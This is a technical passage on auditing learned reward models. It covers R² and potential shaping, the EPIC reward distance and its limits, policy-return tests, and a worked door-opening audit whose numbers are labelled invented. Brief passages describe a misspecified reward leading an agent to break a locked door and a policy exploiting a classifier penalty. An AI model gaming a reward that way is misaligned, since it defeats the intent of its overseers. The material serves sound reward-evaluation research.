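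Even a perfect reward model would also have an accuracy below 100%, because the answers are noisy. If the true reward gap were 1 in every pair, its accuracy would be about 73%. Asking the same people some of the questions again gives a rough idea of how consistent their answers are.

### Why a harmless reshaping can lower R²

When the true reward is available, $R^2$ can be used to compare the learned reward with it step by step, as in Wang and colleagues' results for PRIMT. This can reveal misplaced credit that accuracy on whole trajectories would miss, but $R^2$ can also be low for a reward that leads to exactly the right behaviour.

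In the four-step door example, the true rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0. Suppose a learned reward gives the point for the grip instead of the pull, and takes it back if the arm lets go or the episode ends before the pull. On the successful trajectory its rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0. This is potential shaping, so the best policy is unchanged, but $R^2$ is −1.67. Tripling the true reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged, but gives an $R^2$ of −4.33.

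Rescaling the learned reward before the comparison fixes the second problem but not the first. A low $R^2$ is therefore a reason to look at where the two rewards differ, not proof that the learned one is distorted. The reward that subtracts the point again and one that keeps rewarding the grip can look identical on a successful trajectory, so the test should also include failed attempts and attempts where the arm hovers at the handle.

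A learned reward can guide an agent better than the true one. In Hu and colleagues' navigation example, the learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did and seemed to help the agent more. In a four-legged running task with plentiful answers to preference queries, their agents also scored higher on the true reward than agents trained on it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward included information about later consequences.

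### EPIC and other reward distances

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores harmless changes. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states, $A$ is a random action and $\gamma$ is the discount. The expression adjusts the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ using the average reward for leaving each state. If potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward for arriving at $s'$, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by $\Phi(s')$, and the two changes cancel. The same happens for $s$, and the last term removes any constant.

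EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites. In the door example, it would be 0 for both rewards that $R^2$ penalised.

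The result depends heavily on the coverage distribution. Tien and colleagues measured the distance from learned rewards to the true reward, once on the reward model's training data and once on the behaviour of the policy trained with it. Converting their distances back to correlations gives:

| Learned reward | Correlation on training data | Correlation on the policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
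| Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Error-free answers, feeding task | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Noisy answers, feeding task | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The larger network looks slightly better on the training data, but its reward is uncorrelated with the true reward on the transitions the policy visits. The two networks also swap rank between these sets of transitions when the preference answers are noisy, although those differences are small. An audit should therefore compute EPIC on both sets. Computing it only on the synthetic trajectories would repeat the mistake of testing on pairs made the same way as the training pairs.

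A small EPIC distance comes with a guarantee, but a weak one. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ grows if the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. With the smallest possible $K$ of 1, a reward size of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 160. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would collect only 100, so the bound rules out very little.

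*STARC* (2023) proves a more basic limitation, that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. This means a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. For example, suppose the latch clicks left or right at random after each action, and two rewards both give 100 for left and −100 for right. These click rewards average to zero whatever the agent does. Even if the two rewards otherwise disagree completely about opening the door, with values around 1 and −1, their correlation is about 0.9998 and their distance is 0.01.

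The standard form pairs states and actions at random. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward model outside its training distribution, where its outputs are inaccurate. If the model takes only the current state and action as input, impossible next states don't affect its output, but unfamiliar combinations of state and action still do. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions.

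Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human answers. For example, if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.3 of the true one. They also suggest grouping similar rewards trained with different methods or data, since a large group is more likely to be right. That reasoning fails if every reward in the group was trained on the same faulty edits. Measuring the distance between rewards trained with and without synthetic pairs still shows how much the synthesis changed the reward, but not whether it improved it.

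### The return of a trained policy

Most papers train a policy on the learned reward and measure how well it does the task. This comes closest to measuring what a project needs, but Gleave and colleagues point out that it can mislead in both directions. HalfCheetah is an example of a reasonable reward with a bad policy. A bad reward can also produce a policy that passes the test. Suppose people prefer an open door to a closed one, and a closed one to a broken one, but the reward model ranks broken above closed. The agent opens the door and passes, but if someone later locks the door, the agent breaks it instead of leaving it closed.

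Researchers can tell a bad reward from a failure of reinforcement learning by scoring a reference policy with the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did. If no true reward is available, recordings that people consider good can serve as the reference. Testing the trained policy in changed conditions, such as a simulator with a locked door, can reveal mistakes that don't appear in the usual environment.

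### An audit procedure

A project can combine these measures as follows:

1. Set aside some real trajectories before synthesising anything, and keep every copy, crop or join made from them out of training.
2. Train several reward models on real pairs only and several on a mixture of real and synthetic pairs, with the same total number of labels.
3. Compare their accuracy on held-out real pairs answered by people, with separate results for early behaviour and the latest policy.
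4. Use the synthesis program to make edits that shouldn't matter, and measure how they change each learned reward.
5. Train a classifier to tell synthetic trajectories from real ones.
6. Have people judge a sample of synthetic pairs, mixed with real ones and without the existing labels.
7. Train policies on both rewards, compare how well they do the task, and score a good reference trajectory with each reward.

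The equal budget in step 2 matters because extra synthetic pairs could otherwise help simply by adding data. If a program labels the synthetic pairs for free, it is also worth running a second comparison at equal labelling cost, in which the models trained on real pairs get extra real pairs labelled by the same program. If these models improve as much as those trained with synthetic pairs, synthesis has added no benefit beyond that of the free labels.

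For step 4, a suitable edit might move the open gripper up by a centimetre early in the approach, with the usual smoothing. People should confirm that the edit makes no difference, since one that looks harmless could bring the arm too close to something. Some edits should apply only the smoothing, to separate its effect from that of the movement.

Tien and colleagues describe a classifier that would suit step 5, although they used it to compare training data with the policy's behaviour. They took 50 trajectories from each source, held some out for validation, and trained a small network to identify the source of each state–action pair. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier can't distinguish the two sources. Higher accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, because a draft that opens the door should look different from aimless waving. The classifier is most useful for comparing harmless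 edits with their originals, because any difference it finds there is an editing mark or an irrelevant change.

The classifier is safer as a diagnostic than as part of training. When Tien and colleagues used a fixed classifier to penalise the policy for behaviour that looked unlike the reward model's data, the policy exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team is teaching a robot arm to open doors. An AI model labels the training pairs and also writes and confirms the edited copies, and people answer the test questions. The team trains five reward models on each dataset and averages their outputs.

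| Check (invented results) | Real pairs only | Real and edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 1,000 real | 600 real and 400 edited |
| Accuracy on 200 pairs of early behaviour | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy on 200 pairs from the latest policy | 74% | 66% |
| Harmless edits that lower the reward | 52 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

Overall accuracy is 76% without the edits and 75% with them, so looking only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The two rewards rank 44 of the latest policy's pairs differently. The reward trained only on real pairs is right on 30 of these, and the reward trained with the edits is right on 14. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

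The reward is probably distorted because the reward model has learned to penalise smooth movement. About half of the harmless edits should lower the reward by chance, and 52 do when the model is trained on real pairs. When the training data includes edited pairs, 91 do. A classifier trained on other harmless edits picks out the edited copy 88% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the team smooths the original too. The penalty does more harm as the policy improves and its movements become smoother.

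People then judge 100 of the 400 edited pairs. The AI model had labelled the original as better in all 100. People agree in 70, see no difference in 18, prefer the copy in 4 and call 8 impossible to judge. Allowing for sampling error, the model's labels were right for between 61% and 79% of the edited pairs. The team therefore has to fix both the editing marks and the labels.

They smooth each original in the same places as its copy and have people check the remaining 300 edited pairs. They also label the harmless edits as ties and drop the pairs that nobody can judge. Because they chose these repairs after seeing the test results, they collect new test pairs and make new harmless edits. Accuracy is now 83% on early behaviour and 75% on the latest policy, and 54 of 100 harmless edits lower the reward.

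Finally, the team trains five policies on each reward. Average success is 61% with real pairs only, 49% with the original edits and 70% with the repaired ones. If success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 5 points. The original edits therefore probably did harm, but the 9-point gain from the repaired edits could still be chance. The repairs also used extra human answers. Before crediting the edits with any gain, the team should collect the same number of extra answers on real pairs and train more policies on both rewards.
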